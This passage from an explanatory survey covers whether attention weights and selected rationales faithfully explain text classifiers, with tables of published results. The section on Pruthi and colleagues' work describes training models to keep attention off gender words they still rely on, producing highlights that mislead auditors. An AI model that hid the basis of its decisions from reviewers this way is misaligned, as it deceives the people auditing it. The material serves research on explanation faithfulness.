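| BiLSTM, all equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM, trained as adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Separate words, all equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, taken from BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
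| Separate words, taken from adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. That comparison is slightly unfair for the diabetes dataset, where the weights came from a more extreme adversary that itself scored only 0.690. On IMDB, however, the corresponding adversary still scored 0.905, even though the simple classifier did poorly with its weights.

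These results show that ordinary training gives larger weights to words useful for the task, but not that a heavily weighted word caused a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe the information in the weights as independent of the model, whereas faithfulness concerns one specific model.

The adversarial models also supported part of Jain and Wallace's criticism. They could closely match the original predictions with substantially different attention, although the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that researchers should therefore be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. But two models that agree on the labels may have reached them differently, so different highlights could both be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption that equal predictions imply equal reasoning would rule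 this out, but it is hard to defend for models trained specifically to differ.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to make their attention misleading. They chose a set of forbidden words that the models needed for accurate predictions and added a penalty to the training loss:

L′ = L − λ log(1 − A)

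where A is the total attention on the forbidden words. The penalty grows rapidly as A approaches 1, but nothing in the loss prevents the model from using those words in some other way.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data that the researchers had adjusted to make gender more predictive. A BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy, or 93.3% without the words that indicate gender. Those words received 50.3% of the attention after ordinary training but only 0.08% after training with the penalty, and accuracy was still 96.4%.

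The model's reliance on the forbidden words was clearer in a second task, identifying gender in biographies labelled by their pronouns. The BiLSTM reached only 63.3% accuracy without the pronouns but 100% with them, even when the penalty had reduced the attention on them almost to zero.

To find out how the models still used the pronouns while giving them little attention, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on them to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly because its encoder had already copied the pronouns' information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of a model without an encoder fell to about 50%. That model had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which can contribute a lot even when multiplied by small weights.

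On film reviews with an irrelevant sentence added, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when the penalty moved its attention away from the review, which contained the evidence for the label. BERT, a larger pretrained model, stayed at about 91%.

Three graduate students then reviewed highlighted biographies, 50 for each version of the BiLSTM. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and 0% with the manipulated attention, although both models used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00.

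The group of readers was tiny, but the experiment shows how a company could give an auditor highlights that appear free of bias while the model relies on gender. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such deceptive highlights, only that looking at the weights cannot rule them out.

### Attention in transformers

Most current text classifiers are transformers, which apply attention in successive layers. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights, so there is no single set to display. Each layer also mixes information between positions.

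One response is to combine the layers, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard methods for doing so. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the information a position keeps, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across successive layers. Relevance propagation starts from the score for the predicted class and distributes it backwards through the network, including the parts that are not attention. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that combine attention with gradients generally explain predictions better than attention alone. AttInGrad, a method for medical coding, is one example.

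Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured what raw weights leave out. In each layer, attention adds up vectors vⱼ, one per token, to produce an output vector o. They define the contribution of token j as:

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

A token's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight, the relative length of its vector and how closely the vector's direction matches that of the output. If the vector points the opposite way, the contribution is negative, however large the weight.

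In Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in how much tokens contributed to a layer's output, mainly because the first token tends to receive a lot of attention but contribute very little. Without the first token, attention explained 44.9%, and attention combined with direction explained 83.4%. Raw attention was also the worst of four measures at identifying important tokens in tests that removed tokens from the computation of four language models. Even the contributions don't fully account for the final prediction, because they describe the output of a single layer.

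Other recent work found useful information in attention by choosing or combining heads. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, so each answer showed whether the model had relied on the passage or on its memory. Highlights from a head in the last layer typically reduced the uncertainty about which source the model had used by about 9%.

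Even the best highlights gave readers limited help. One method took highlights from an attention head, chosen from any layer because it favoured the given answer over the alternative. These removed about 16.5% of the uncertainty. Highlights made by deleting tokens one at a time removed 19.8%, though their results varied more. When the task was to tell which of two passages the model had used, the chosen head's highlights removed 24.9%, compared with 17.9% for deletion.

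*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) feeds the attention weights of all heads into a second model, which learns to predict how the output would change if parts of the text were missing. This method performs about as well as others that need far more computation. Both approaches choose or combine heads according to their effect on the output, which a plain attention map does not do. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues, looking at attention without intervening in the model cannot establish what caused a prediction.

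### Explaining DR-CAML with a simpler model

We can also ignore attention and train a model that is easier to understand to imitate the classifier. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, did this for DR-CAML, the variant of CAML that also learns from code descriptions. They trained 8,922 linear models, one for each code, to predict DR-CAML's probabilities from the words in a discharge summary. Each word has a fixed coefficient for each code, and the highlight consists of the words with the largest coefficients.

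The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing the imitation's outputs with DR-CAML's on new summaries. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, was 0.794. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, was 0.498. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the hospital's codes had correlations with DR-CAML of −0.195 and 0.036, so the imitation had clearly learned something about DR-CAML. But it was still far from a replacement, with a precision at 8 of 0.483 on the hospital's actual codes, compared with 0.701 for DR-CAML.

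DR-CAML and the linear model could agree on every output while relying on different words. Suppose nearly every summary from one hospital that mentions "diabetes" also mentions "metformin", a common diabetes drug. If DR-CAML relied on the diagnosis and the linear model on the drug, their outputs would differ only on the few summaries containing one word without the other. A linear model based on individual words also cannot represent word order, whereas DR-CAML reads ten-word windows and can learn that "no evidence of pneumonia" differs from "evidence of pneumonia". Correlated outputs show that the linear model approximates DR-CAML's behaviour well on similar notes, which is useful but a weaker property than faithfulness.

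The imitation's highlights also appeared more plausible, with 65 of 99 counted as informative compared with 48 for DR-CAML. But no physician rated either set. Wood-Doughty and colleagues estimated the ratings with a classifier, as in their later study, and it agreed with the physician from the CAML study only 67% of the time. Always answering "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time, since by their count 42% of the original snippets had been rated informative.

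Wood-Doughty and colleagues report the difference between 65 and 48 as statistically significant, but their test treats the estimated ratings as if they were real ones. When they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the 95% intervals were 39 to 59 for the imitation and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML. These intervals overlap, and the imitation's score of 65 lies above its interval. They attribute the low intervals to the classifier's poorly calibrated probabilities. A physician would have to read the new highlights to show whether they are more convincing.

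## Models that select text and classify only the selection

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the words that the selector has chosen. This avoids one problem with attention weights, which are hard to interpret partly because the part of the model that decides the label receives the whole text.

### What the design guarantees

The predictor receives only the selected text, so the rest of the input can affect the label only by changing what is selected. Suppose the selector selects "dull mess" from the review "This film is a dull mess from start to finish". If we rewrote the ending and the selector still selected "dull mess", the predictor would receive the same input and give the same output.

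*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. That is true of the selection as a whole, but the predictor might use only some of the selected words, for example relying on "dull" and ignoring "mess". The guarantee also doesn't cover the selector, whose choice can depend on the discarded words and can even reveal the label to the predictor. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that their version of the design cannot explain why it selected a passage or how the predictor used it.

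### Learning to select from labels alone

Most training data has labels but no marked passages, so the selector has to learn from the labels which words to keep. In the model by Lei and colleagues, the selector is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. It then uses that probability to draw a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) for the word. The resulting list z₁, …, zₙ is called a mask.

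The predictor reads only the words marked 1 and outputs a rating ỹ, which training compares with the true rating y:

cost(z) = (ỹ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared error is low when the selected words are enough for a correct prediction. The λ₁ term adds a penalty for every selected word, since otherwise the selector could keep the whole text. The λ₂ term adds a penalty for every switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

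For example, suppose the review's true rating is 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02. The predicted ratings below are invented.

| | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected words | dull mess | film, dull, start |
| Predicted rating | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Length penalty | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Switching penalty | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 |
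| Cost | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Mask A switches twice, at the start and end of the phrase, while Mask B switches six times because no two of its three words are adjacent. Most of the difference in loss comes from the penalty on switches, so a selection can have the lower loss because it switches less often as well as because it predicts the label.

### Why sampling needs a gradient estimator

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This works for the predictor once the mask is fixed, but not for the selector. Raising the probability of selecting "dull" from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged, and occasionally flips a 0 to a 1. Wu (2022) explains in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* that the gradient of a hard choice is either zero or undefined, so it can't guide training.

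The expected cost does change smoothly with the selector's parameters θ, because it weights the cost of every possible mask by its probability:

minimise Σ_z p(z | x) cost(z)

However, a ten-word review has 1,024 possible masks, and an average beer review of 145 words has more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore used a method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient from samples:

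∂E[cost] / ∂θ = E[cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ]

In practice, the model samples a few masks, multiplies the loss for each by the gradient of that mask's log-probability, and averages the results. This requires computing the loss for each mask, but not its derivative with respect to the selection.

Suppose that A and B are the only possible masks and that the selector chooses A with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid function and p is currently 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A draw of A gives 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035, and a draw of B gives 0.19 × (−0.5) = −0.095. They average −0.03, which is the exact gradient. Training moves θ against the gradient, so A, which has the lower loss, becomes more likely.

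But if the model draws only A, the estimate is positive and training makes the better mask less likely. Such errors average out over many draws, but they make training noisy. Subtracting the average cost of 0.13 from each mask's cost would solve the problem here, since both draws would then give −0.03. Lei and colleagues suggested such techniques, known as variance reduction, as a possible improvement.

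### Results on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested the model on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. The ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the smell rating from praise of the taste. To reduce this problem, they trained each model on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less closely related.

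The test set was 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect that each sentence discussed. Precision is the percentage of selected words that come from sentences about the right aspect.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, highest-scoring words | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Largest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
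| Words selected by selector | 14% | 7% | 7% |

The selector was much better than attention at finding the right sentences, even though it had learned only from ratings. This is evidence that its selections are plausible, but the test is easy. Any word in a sentence about smell counts as correct, including "the", and precision does not penalise the model for missing relevant sentences. If the selector picks the wrong words, the prediction is still guaranteed to depend only on those words.

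### Masks that allow gradients

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoided REINFORCE by changing how the selector draws the mask. Their selector gives each word two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a probability distribution called HardKuma. With typical settings, a draw works as follows:

u = a random number between 0 and 1

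k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

z = min(1, max(0, −0.1 + 1.2k))

The last step stretches k slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it to that range, so z can be exactly 0 or 1. For example, when a and b are both 0.5, u = 0.1 gives z = 0, u = 0.5 gives z = 0.575 and u = 0.9 gives z = 1.

All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the selector. For a draw such as 0.575, a small change in a or b changes z slightly, so the gradient of the prediction error can reach the selector. Draws of exactly 0 or 1 pass on no such gradient, but the length penalty still provides a gradient for every word because the probability of a 0 has an exact formula.

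The predictor receives each word's vector multiplied by that word's z. A word with z = 0.575 is weakened but still reaches the predictor, so an accurate highlight has to include it. Bastings and colleagues therefore count every word with a nonzero z as selected.

They also replaced the fixed length penalty with one that adjusts during training until the model selects a target percentage of the text. On the beer reviews, precision rose to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, while the model selected about as many words as before. On film-review sentences with five possible labels, the model reached 45.8% accuracy using about 40% of the words. A version trained with REINFORCE reached 42.2%, and a model given the full text reached 47.4%.

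Many later models draw their masks with Gumbel-softmax, another method that puts the randomness in a separate source. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes Gumbel-softmax as the usual practice. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses a "straight-through" version, which passes a strict mask of zeros and ones to the predictor but calculates gradients as if the mask were smooth. This prevents weakened words from reaching the predictor but makes the gradients systematically somewhat wrong. According to Wu, straight-through methods still work well in practice. *Learn from A Rationalist* also penalises the squared difference between the number of words selected and a target, and trains the model partly by having it imitate another model.

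Some difficulties of joint training remain even with differentiable masks. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that select-then-predict models built on pretrained language models tend to choose poor rationales.

### Training the selector separately

If people have marked the relevant passages, the selector can learn from those directly, without a gradient from the predictor. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) built such a pipeline in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. The model received a full article on a clinical trial and a question naming a treatment, a comparison treatment and an outcome. It had to decide whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference, relative to the comparison. Doctors wrote and answered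 10,137 questions about 2,419 articles and marked the supporting text.

The selector learned to recognise sentences that contained marked text, and a separate classifier then received only the sentences the selector had flagged. This arrangement is easier to train than a joint model, but the classifier cannot use evidence that the selector misses.

| What the classifier receives | Macro-F1 for the label |
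|---|---|
| Question only | 0.472 |
| Question and sentences from the selector (best neural pipeline) | 0.417 |
| Question and full article, with the best attention method | 0.520 |
| Question and evidence marked by doctors | 0.739 |

The classifier did far better when given the right evidence than any model that had to find it in articles averaging 4,200 words. The pipeline's weakness was therefore its selector, and the full pipeline did worse than a model that never received the article.

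The result for questions alone also shows that the guarantee is incomplete. Some kinds of treatment tend to produce significant results, so the question itself contains clues to the label. In tasks like this, the predictor usually receives the full question along with the selected text, so it could base the label entirely on the question even when the highlight contains good evidence.

Researchers still build such pipelines. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) trains a selector on sentence labels from a group of teacher models, which avoids the cost of having people label the sentences. It compares a classifier that receives only the selected sentences with one that also receives the full report. Only the first is guaranteed to base its prediction on the selected sentences alone.

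### Turning importance scores into selections

FRESH, the method developed by Jain and colleagues, needs neither marked passages nor joint training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and calculate an importance score for every word, using attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
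3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts and use it for all predictions.

Suppose the words in the film review score 0.30 for "dull", 0.25 for "mess", 0.12 for "start" and 0.05 for "a", and we keep three words. Choosing individual words gives "dull", "mess" and "start", while choosing a continuous passage gives "a dull mess".

The scores don't have to explain the original classifier faithfully. Even if attention highlights the wrong words, the new classifier can base its label only on those words. FRESH thus avoids the dispute over attention by using the weights to choose an input rather than to explain a prediction. But this guarantee applies only to the new classifier, and the rationale may misrepresent how the original one made its decision.

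Jain et al. compared FRESH with the methods of Lei et al. and Bastings et al., implementing all of them with BERT-type encoders. They report macro-F1 rather than accuracy. For each method, the table gives the highest average score among its variants.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
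| AG News (news topics) | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Evidence Inference (trial abstracts) | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Movies (full film reviews) | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

FRESH scored one to nine points lower than a classifier that used the full text. The largest loss was on SST, where the selected 20% of an average sentence is only three or four words. The selected 30% of a film review is more than 200 words, so good results there are less surprising.

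FRESH was also more stable. Over five training runs on SST, its best variants scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the best variant of the REINFORCE method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The comparison slightly favours FRESH, because its reported results are the best of four variants and those for the other methods are the best of two. Jain and colleagues also did not search for better settings for the differentiable masks. They suggest that replacing word vectors with zeros may disrupt pretrained transformers, which could explain part of that method's poor results.

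People also tried to guess the label from the rationale alone, using 100 examples from each of two datasets. For film reviews, they were right 92% of the time with unbroken passages from FRESH, 84% with random passages of the same length and 99% with passages that annotators had marked. On MultiRC, accuracy was 69% with FRESH, 65% with random passages and 87% with the annotators' passages. FRESH's rationales were only slightly more useful to readers than random text, even though the classifier performed almost as well with them as with the full text.

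### Selecting one sentence

A selector can also choose whole sentences, which are easier to read than scattered words. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) built a model that bases each prediction on a single sentence. It splits the document into sentences and runs the same BERT classifier on each one, along with the question or claim if there is one. Each run produces the highest-scoring label, whose score is used as the confidence. The model returns the sentence with the highest confidence as the rationale and that sentence's label as its prediction.

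During training, each sentence also has a loss lᵢ, which is low if the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The model minimises a weighted sum:

L = Σ wᵢ lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the sentence with the highest confidence score. Suppose two sentences have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and τ = 1. With confidence scores of 3 and 1, the total loss is about 0.33. With the scores reversed, it is about 1.77. Training therefore raises the confidence scores of sentences that lead to the right label, and it needs no sampling because every step is differentiable.

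This design also limits the selector, which scores each sentence without any information from the others. A discarded sentence can therefore affect the result only by competing for selection. But the model also cannot use an earlier sentence to identify who "she" refers to.

Glockner and colleagues tested the model with and without rationale supervision, meaning extra training on the sentences that annotators had marked. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with Wikipedia articles. In MultiRC, the task is to decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. All scores are out of 100.

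| | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1, BERT with full text | 90.2 | 67.3 | 90.1 |
| Label F1, one sentence, unsupervised | 90.1 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
| Label F1, one sentence, supervised | 90.7 | 67.4 | 85.6 |
| Token F1, unsupervised | 73.7 | 20.9 | 7.8 |
| Token F1, supervised | 85.1 | 45.0 | 15.3 |

On FEVER, classifying a claim from one selected sentence worked as well as using the whole article. For the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages, the sentence "Crawford married four times" is enough. The documents in this dataset also contain evidence for or against a claim, but not both, so the model never learns from contradictory examples. It can simply assign low confidence to irrelevant sentences.

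Film reviews often praise some things and criticise others. One negative review in the dataset calls several scenes and performances good before concluding that "the film ultimately fails". During training, the praise has the label "negative" like the rest of the review. The model has to learn either to treat praise as a sign of a negative review or to be less confident about clear praise, and both make it harder to recognise positive reviews. Without supervision, the model found 93% of the negative reviews in the development data but only 32% of the positive ones.

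With supervision, the label score rose to 85.6, so one sentence often contains the reviewer's verdict, and the unsupervised model's main problem was finding that sentence. Token F1 remained low even with supervision, partly because the human rationales cover about 31% of an average review, more than any single sentence can cover.

Selecting individual tokens produced the opposite pattern, with better results on film reviews than on FEVER. For the REINFORCE method without supervision, Glockner and colleagues quote a label F1 of 92.0 and a token F1 of 32.2 on film reviews, but 71.8 and zero on FEVER. Scattered words can combine opinions from across a review, but checking a factual claim usually takes a complete statement. The two methods also differ in how they learn, so the size of the selected unit may not explain the whole gap.

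Because these models classify only the text they select, their selections can expose a classifier's weaknesses, as happened on MultiRC. Every question in that dataset is supposed to require at least two sentences, yet a model limited to one did about as well as BERT with the full passage. The selected sentences shared many words with the question and answer, which suggests that the classifier relied on matching words instead of combining facts.

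The claim or question can also contribute more to the label than the highlighted sentence does. The unsupervised model's label F1 fell to 65.1 on a version of FEVER designed so that clues in the claims' wording no longer helped. The model had rarely chosen the claim-only option, so its highlights had given little indication that it depended on those clues.

Supervision can also make a model select text that its predictor doesn't need. Glockner and colleagues built a version for MultiRC that could select two sentences. With supervision, it often selected the same sentence as the unsupervised version plus another one. In the cases where it did this and answered "true", removing the added sentence left the answer unchanged 96.8% of the time. They therefore consider rationales learned without supervision more trustworthy, although these match human rationales less well.

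*MIL-BERT* (2026) develops selection further for documents of any length, using idempotent selectors, which return the same excerpt when applied to their own output.

### Optimising a mask for a finished classifier

The methods described so far all require a new model. MaRC, which Brinner and Zarrieß first published in 2023, instead searches for a rationale for an already trained classifier. More recent studies still use MaRC.

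For each text, MaRC gives every word a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's vector xᵢ with an uninformative padding vector b:

x̃ᵢ = λᵢ xᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) b

It also creates the complement x̃ᶜ, in which the words kept in x̃ disappear and the others return. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask while the classifier stays fixed:

minimise −log p(c | x̃) + log p(c | x̃ᶜ) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

Here c is the class to explain. The first term favours masks that keep enough text for the classifier to predict c, and the second favours masks that leave no evidence for c in the remaining text. Ω_λ penalises long selections, and Ω_σ penalises differences between the mask values of neighbouring words so that the selection consists of phrases.

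On film reviews, MaRC's highlights were somewhat more like human ones than those of two other methods, although the classifier had learned only from labels. MaRC reached a token F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.436 for LIME and 0.432 for a method that hides parts of the text in turn.

MaRC doesn't guarantee that the excluded text had no effect on the label, because the classifier had the whole review when it chose the label. The mask shows only which words are enough to produce the same label in an artificial, partly blanked-out text. The mask also depends on which label is being explained. The original method explained the correct label, whereas *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) explained the predicted label when applying MaRC to cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Explaining the predicted label is more realistic, since the correct label is unknown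 in actual use. As the title indicates, legal experts disagreed with the resulting rationales.

FRESH accepts any importance scores, so it could use MaRC's masks to train a new classifier that is guaranteed to use only the selected text. However, MaRC's search takes two to three minutes per text for a standard BERT model. Preparing the 2,000 film reviews would take about three to four days, and every new review would need its own search before the classifier could label it.

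## How a selected rationale can mislead

A select-then-predict model guarantees only that the predictor uses nothing but the selected words. The selector processes the whole text, so it can infer the label itself and encode it in its choice of words.

Suppose we add a comma to the film review, write a second review to match, and count punctuation marks as tokens:

- "This film is a dull mess, from start to finish." (negative)
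- "This film is a quiet joy, from start to finish." (positive)

The selector could learn to keep only a comma from each negative review and only a full stop from each positive one. The predictor then only has to learn that a comma means "negative" and a full stop means "positive". If the selector always identifies the right label, the predictor is always right too.

The guarantee holds, because the predictor receives only a punctuation mark. But the highlight leaves out the words that determined the label. Changing "dull mess" to "quiet joy" turns the first review into the second, which moves the selection from the comma to the full stop and reverses the label.

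Training can even favour this arrangement. In the earlier example, selecting "dull mess" gave a loss of 0.07 under the objective of Lei and colleagues. With the same penalties, selecting the comma adds 0.01 for its length and 0.04 for its two switches. If the predictor gives exactly the right rating, the total loss is 0.05, which is lower than the loss for "dull mess".

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) used this code of commas and full stops as an illustration, but trained models sometimes come close to it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a positive beer review from which the model selected only a full stop, though the paper calls the example cherry-picked.

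In the comma example, the selection encodes the label and the selected tokens are meaningless. These two failures can also occur separately. In a third kind of failure, the selector first determines a label and then picks sensible-looking text to match it.

### Labels hidden in the mask

Label leakage occurs when the selector passes its own decision to the predictor through the choice of tokens instead of through their meaning. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that training a selector and predictor together can favour it. In outline, the argument is:

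1. The selector reads the whole input, so it can classify it.
2. It keeps only the token at position 1 for the first label, only the token at position 2 for the second label, and so on.
3. The predictor learns which position stands for which label and ignores the token itself.
4. If the input fully determines the label, these predictions are perfect. Because every selected token adds a penalty, the best solution selects at most one.

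This requires at least as many positions as labels, which text usually has. If the input leaves some doubt about the label, the selector can use combinations of positions instead, and each possible mask could stand for a different probability, such as a 70% chance that the review is negative. The proof describes the best possible solution, which training may not find.

Jethani and colleagues found such a solution in practice. They trained L2X, a method that learns the selector and predictor jointly, to recognise handwritten digits from one pixel out of 784. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. They then trained a separate evaluator on images with pixels hidden at random, so that it could not learn the selector's code. Given the pixels L2X had selected, the evaluator was right only 11.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among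 ten digits. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same check.

The evidence for text is less dramatic. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict a model's labels from its masks alone, without the words. The table gives the percentage of labels this classifier predicted correctly.

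| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Most of these results are clearly above chance, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that they don't prove the predictors used the masks. A mask reveals the length of the text and the location of the selected passages, and these may differ between labels even if the selector isn't encoding the label in the mask.

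A second test partly addresses this. Jacovi and Goldberg counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens in the selected text, and predicted the labels from those counts. On IMDB, the counts correctly predicted 57.8% of the labels from Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 51.2% for the same counts taken over the full reviews. Selection had made these counts more informative about the label.

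A model can also signal a label by omission. If the selector highlights criticism in negative reviews and neutral words in all the others, the predictor can treat the absence of criticism as a sign of a positive review. Given the highlight "from start", the predictor would then choose the label "positive", even though the highlight contains no praise.

### Agreement on meaningless tokens

Yu and colleagues describe a broader problem they call degeneration. Training rewards the selector and predictor for accurate labels and short selections, but not for selecting meaningful words, so the two parts can learn to use any tokens that distinguish the labels, including punctuation.

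Degenerate rationales can look reasonable. Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on passages about the appearance of beers, penalising it for selecting more than three phrases or more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colours, such as "yellow" and "dark-brown", which usually come at the start of these passages. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector had divided the colours into two groups, one for each label.

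A beer's colour is part of its appearance, so a reader might well accept these highlights, and some colours may be real evidence of a low rating. But the model reached only 76.4% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. The gap is consistent with a code that worked on the training reviews but worked poorly on new ones.

### Deciding first and choosing text to match

The selected words can also be meaningful and still hide the reason for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose most reviews mentioning Iran in the training data happened to be negative, and the selector has learned this. If it is also trained to imitate human rationales, it may label the review negative because of "Iran" but highlight "disappointed".

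The predictor can learn to use information from words the selector leaves out. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative, since some say "not disappointed". Fifty of the 100 also mention Iran, and 45 of those are negative. If the selector highlights "disappointed" only when "Iran" is also present, 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative, instead of 60%. The predictor can then label these reviews negative with more confidence because they mention Iran, even though it never receives that word.

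This failure is hard to spot because the predictor uses "disappointed" in its ordinary sense. Someone disputing the label would argue about whether the complaint outweighs "interesting", but the real problem is how "Iran" affects the model.

The same difficulty arises whenever a text contains mixed evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a review of a book holder that praises its strength but complains about its price and loose clamps. They compare two hypothetical highlights and consider the one that is easier to understand much less useful, because the selector must have made hidden decisions to produce it.

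One solution, predict-select-verify, changes the order of the steps. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then selects words that support that label, and a final step checks that they do. Readers can then treat the highlight as evidence for a label the model has already assigned. The labels remain as accurate as the original classifier's.

This approach loses the original guarantee. As with MaRC, a successful check shows only that the selected words support the label, and many different selections may pass. Jacovi and Goldberg narrow the choice by looking for contrastive evidence, which supports the predicted label over a particular alternative.

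### Making the remaining text uninformative

Yu and colleagues keep the original order but add a second predictor, which tries to recover the label from the unselected words. If the model selects only a comma, "dull mess" remains in the text and the second predictor succeeds. The selector therefore receives a penalty:

penalty = max(0, Lₚ − L_c + h)

Here Lₚ is the prediction loss with the selected text, L_c is the loss with the remaining text, and h is the required gap between them. Suppose h = 0.5. If the selector picks the comma and both predictors do well, with losses of 0.1 each, the penalty is 0.5. If the selector picks "dull mess" instead, Lₚ is still 0.1, but the second predictor can do no better than chance between two labels, so L_c rises to about 0.69 and the penalty falls to zero.

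They also tested a selector that receives a predicted label from an ordinary classifier that has read the full text. Having the label should make it easier for the selector to find supporting words. It also makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words without finding support for it.

The table gives results for beer appearance, all as percentages. The first two columns of results are for full reviews, with 10% of the words selected. Precision again refers to the selected words. The last two are for passages that discuss only appearance, with about eight words selected.

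| Model | Accuracy, full reviews | Precision, full reviews | Accuracy, appearance passages | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| With second predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| With label-aware selector | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| With both | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

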